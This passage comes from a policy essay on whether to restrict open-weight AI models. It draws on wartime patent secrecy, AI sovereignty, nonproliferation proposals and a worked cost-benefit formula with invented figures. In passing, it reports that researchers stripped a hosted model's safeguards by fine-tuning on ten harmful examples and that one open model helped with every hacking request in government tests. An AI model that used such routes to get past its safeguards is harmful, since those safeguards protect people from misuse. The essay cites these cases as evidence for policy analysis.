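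Secrecy also hurt customers. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions.

The orders also seem to have kept inventions secret. Once officials lifted them in 1945, words that had first appeared in the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books. Military censorship was ending at about the same time, so the patent orders can't account for all of the earlier secrecy. The sealed inventions also had few holders at the start, which made them easier to contain than a training method that several AI companies already use.

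### What would people lose without open weights?

Nobody has measured the benefits of open-weight AI this carefully. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) acknowledges that direct economic evidence is limited and uses evidence from related technologies instead. It cites a European Commission study that valued openly shared technology at €65 billion to €95 billion a year for the European Union, and a projection from another study that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run. It also notes that GitHub, a code-sharing site, had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before.

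NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter that many technology companies signed, also relies on the history of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. The comparison supports the claim that sharing lets many people build on the same work. It is weaker on security, because programmers can find and fix flaws by reading open-source code but can't do so by reading a model's weights.

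These figures also describe the value of everything open, whereas most proposed restrictions would cover only the newest and most dangerous models. A hospital that can still download last year's model loses only the newer model's advantage over it. That advantage may be small for reading X-rays and large for finding software flaws. A ban on all open weights would sacrifice far more of that value. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour companies that sell closed ones. Gross similarly notes that established firms can gain from secrecy when it holds back their competitors.

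In January 2025 the Commerce Department left open weights out of its export controls because their economic and social benefits "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in a LessWrong post, *The Open Weight Paradox*. The department made that judgment 19 months before Zhipu released GLM-5.3, so it may no longer hold.

Open models also differ a lot in their safeguards. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites government tests in which a DeepSeek model helped with every request about hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them (CNAS, 2026). Better safeguards would stop some casual misuse without restricting access to the weights.

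### Who can switch off a country's AI?

Most countries can't train a leading model, and many can't host one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. China and the United States together had 49 of these centres, and the rest of the world had 52. Open weights are one of the few ways for other countries to get what policymakers call AI sovereignty, which means running capable AI on their own machines, in their own languages, without another government's permission.

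The June 2026 order made the risk of depending on a hosted model obvious. Lawfare reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model any company could download and run across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as free of export-control risk. Models take much longer than a day or two to build, so the order can explain only the timing and the advertising. But the advertising suggests these developers thought customers were worried about depending on hosted models. Saif Khan, an AI policy expert quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models as a result.

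An earlier American rule created a similar incentive. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the January 2025 controls covered the weights of advanced models trained on American-controlled chips unless the developer published them. A foreign developer could therefore escape the controls by publishing the weights.

China may not remain a dependable source either. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers models that contain restricted technology and are deployed abroad, but not access through an API. Foreign customers could keep using these models on a Chinese company's terms, but might no longer be able to run the newest ones themselves.

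Vivek Chilukuri's CNAS analysis that month, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, treated the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights, with consequences for every country that had planned its AI around them. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in Singapore's The Straits Times, argues that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models now but is making clear that it can. It predicts that stopping the flow would hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions more than China's own industry.

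Open weights give a country only partial independence. Nobody can switch off the copies it has already downloaded, but they will be out of date within a year or two, and it still needs chips and engineers to run them. Lawfare compares open weights with the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia. Ethiopia took years to regain some bargaining power, and needed a second Chinese supplier to do it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models of its own, which would at least give other countries a second source.

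### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that governments should keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states, much as they do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Under their proposal, governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, as they do with uranium. Developers would guard the weights of their best models like other sensitive information. Companies would also screen what customers do with AI, as DNA suppliers check orders for known pathogens.

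They don't expect these controls to hold back the United States or China. They rely instead on deterrence between large powers, where each side can sabotage a rival project that threatens it. Their plan is more realistic than a general ban because rivals can share an interest in keeping weapons from terrorists while still competing with each other.

China's recent behaviour gives this some support. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging policy under which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside China. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to models, possibly including a ban on public release. But Beijing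 also wants an advantage over Washington, and would probably keep a model inside China for that reason even if terrorists had no use for it.

The comparison with uranium is harder to defend, because running a finished model takes few chips and GLM-5.3 is already public. An article in Just Security argues that controls can gain time but are unlikely to succeed while developers on every continent share and adapt models. The article is mainly about which country will lead in AI, a question Hendrycks and colleagues treat as separate. But their plan still needs nearly every capable developer to keep its most dangerous weights private, because one public release makes the model available to the groups they worry about most.

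Controls on publication also do little about hostile governments. Anthropic says in its position on open weights that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for China's military. Only chip controls and protecting American weights would slow the development of such a model.

### What does a release add?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask how much an open model adds to the risk from what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and closed models. An analyst using their method first describes a specific threat, how serious it already is and what defences exist. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the open model adds, considers how easily the defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of misuse and found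 the research too incomplete to show how much risk open models added.

In a RAND experiment from January 2024, teams planned a mock biological attack, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. The plans made with the model were not measurably more viable. Testing only whether the model answered dangerous questions, without comparing it with the internet alone, could have made it seem much more useful to attackers than it was. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the result doesn't show that current models are safe, and the experiment is worth repeating with them.

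R Street Institute's *Model Panic* applies similar reasoning to Mythos and asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. But even a restriction that only makes access harder can still hold back opportunists.

Judging each release against the last one can also let a large risk build up in small steps. Suppose developers publish any model that helps attackers at most 5 percent more than the best public one. After 14 releases at that limit, attackers would have about twice as much help, even though every developer followed the rule. The January 2025 American controls had this weakness. They exempted closed models that were less powerful than the most powerful open one, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control. Regulators could avoid the problem by measuring added risk from a fixed date or by capping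 the total.

Kapoor and colleagues' method can favour restriction as well as release. In 2024 it gave little reason to restrict open models over hacking. It gave more reason in August 2026, because a public model that could write exploits about as well as Mythos Preview offered attackers a capability most of them didn't have.

### Does restriction push AI out of sight?

Gomes worries that restricting open models without offering a good alternative may reduce what authorities can see more than it reduces the danger. People who lose legal access can turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or private copies. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their company had banned.

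Gomes also argues that restricting open weights misses part of the problem. Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, with ten harmful examples and for less than 20 cents.

The smuggling case and the survey don't involve restrictions on open weights, so they show only that some people evade controls. Publishing the weights also gives up most of the visibility Gomes wants to protect. Suppose 1,000 people would run a new model privately if its weights were published. If the developer instead offers the model only through its own servers, and 700 of them accept while 300 find another private model, the developer can monitor 700 people instead of none. The serious attackers are probably among the other 300, but the developer couldn't have monitored them if it had published the weights either.

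The argument is much stronger against restrictions on hosted models. The June 2026 order stopped people from using Fable 5, where Anthropic could watch for misuse, but left them free to run Kimi K2.7 privately instead.

Gomes would keep weights widely available and put the controls in the hardware, with chips that record or limit what they run. This could make misuse harder without stopping a university from downloading a model. But Gomes acknowledges that the chips people already own don't have these features. Monitoring everybody's computing could also invade more people's privacy than restricting a few models would.

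### A rule for deciding

These arguments are largely about quantities that a simple rule can put side by side: restrict a model when the expected harm averted during the delay exceeds the value lost over the same time. The harm averted should include later attacks that fail because defenders used the delay to prepare. In symbols, a restriction is worthwhile if

H₀ − H(D) > F + v × D.

Here H₀ is the expected harm if the developer publishes the model now, and H(D) is the expected harm if it becomes public after D months. F is the one-off cost of setting up the restriction, and v is the value that legitimate users lose each month.

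Suppose a hypothetical model is good at breaking into hospital software, and its developer expects someone else to publish an equally good one in ten months. Public access would cause $40 million a month in damage beyond what attackers can already do. Defenders need six months to repair the software, after which the damage would fall to $10 million a month. Restricting access would cost $60 million to set up, and legitimate users would lose $15 million a month.

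If the developer publishes immediately, the expected damage over two years is 6 × 40 + 18 × 10 = $420 million. If it waits ten months and defenders use the time, the expected damage is 14 × 10 = $140 million. The delay prevents $280 million of expected damage and costs 60 + 10 × 15 = $210 million, so the restriction has a net benefit of $70 million.

| Invented case | Harm averted | Value lost | Net result |
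|---|---|---|---|
| Ten months, used for repairs | $280 million | $210 million | +$70 million |
| Six months, used for repairs | $240 million | $150 million | +$90 million |
| Two months, used for repairs | $80 million | $90 million | −$10 million |
| Ten months, but repairs start only on release | $100 million | $210 million | −$110 million |
| Ten months, no repairs before release, and a risk of irreversible catastrophe | $600 million | $210 million | +$390 million |

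A two-month delay is too short to recover the cost of setting up the restriction. A ten-month delay is wasted if nobody starts the repairs. Six months is the best choice in the table, because each month after that averts only $10 million of harm but costs legitimate users $15 million.

The last row adds a catastrophe that nobody could repair, valued at $50 billion, with a one in 1,000 chance of happening in each month that the model is public. This adds $50 million a month to the expected harm, enough to justify the restriction even if defenders make no use of the delay. But if the chance is one in 10,000, the delay averts only $150 million in expected harm and the restriction is no longer worth its cost. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well, so people who agree about everything else can still disagree about restricting a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

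A separate reason to wait is that a developer can't recall weights once it has published them. Suppose publishing has a one in ten chance of allowing an attack costing $3 billion, and three months of reliable testing would reveal the danger. Waiting costs $60 million + 3 × $15 million = $105 million and avoids an expected loss of $300 million. If the developer could recall the weights, it might reasonably publish first and withdraw them at the first sign of trouble.

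Whether a restriction is worth it also depends on what other models are available. If a free rival already gave attackers and legitimate users four fifths of what the new model offers, a ten-month delay would avert only $56 million of harm. Legitimate users would lose less too, but setting up the restriction would still bring the total cost to $90 million.

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them, so a restriction can pass even if hospitals receive all the benefit and a few small companies go bankrupt. Governments could compensate the losers, but the wartime patent law offered inventors payment only if the government used their invention and eventually granted the patent.

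### Cheaper restrictions

A restriction does less harm if it covers only what is dangerous. The wartime Patent Office sealed one application in 25, but between 2005 and 2015 it sealed only about one in 5,000. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose tiers of release for AI models, based on safety test results. A developer might then have to keep a model with proven hacking abilities on its own servers but could publish a translation model straight away. Narrow rules need good tests, though, or a dangerous model may pass by mistake.

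Expiry dates help because officials have little reason to lift a restriction once it is in place. During the war, any one of four agencies could have an application sealed, but all four had to agree before the office lifted an order early, a process that could take six months. One official described a natural tendency to "play it safe". A 1951 law limited each order to one year unless the responsible agency renewed it. For an AI model, officials could base the first deadline on how long defenders expect to need, and require new evidence for any extension so that renewal does not become a formality.

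Exemptions for defenders can prevent some of the worst harms of containment. Gross found no drop in citations for the secret patents of government research contractors, who could ask to share their inventions with trusted partners. Project Glasswing works similarly, but large companies can qualify more easily than volunteers. A bank would be less well protected if an exemption covered its security team but not the maintainers of the software it uses. Developers could also approve incident responders in advance, so that responders don't have to apply during an attack.

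People also need a way to appeal restrictions. Inventors had none under the 1940 law and gained one in 1951. Appeals over AI have to be fast because a model can lose much of its value in a few months. The June 2026 order ended before a court ruled on Legion LegalTech's lawsuit. Vagle's proposed free-speech protections would make the government justify a restriction promptly. An independent panel with access to the model could also test the government's technical claims within days.
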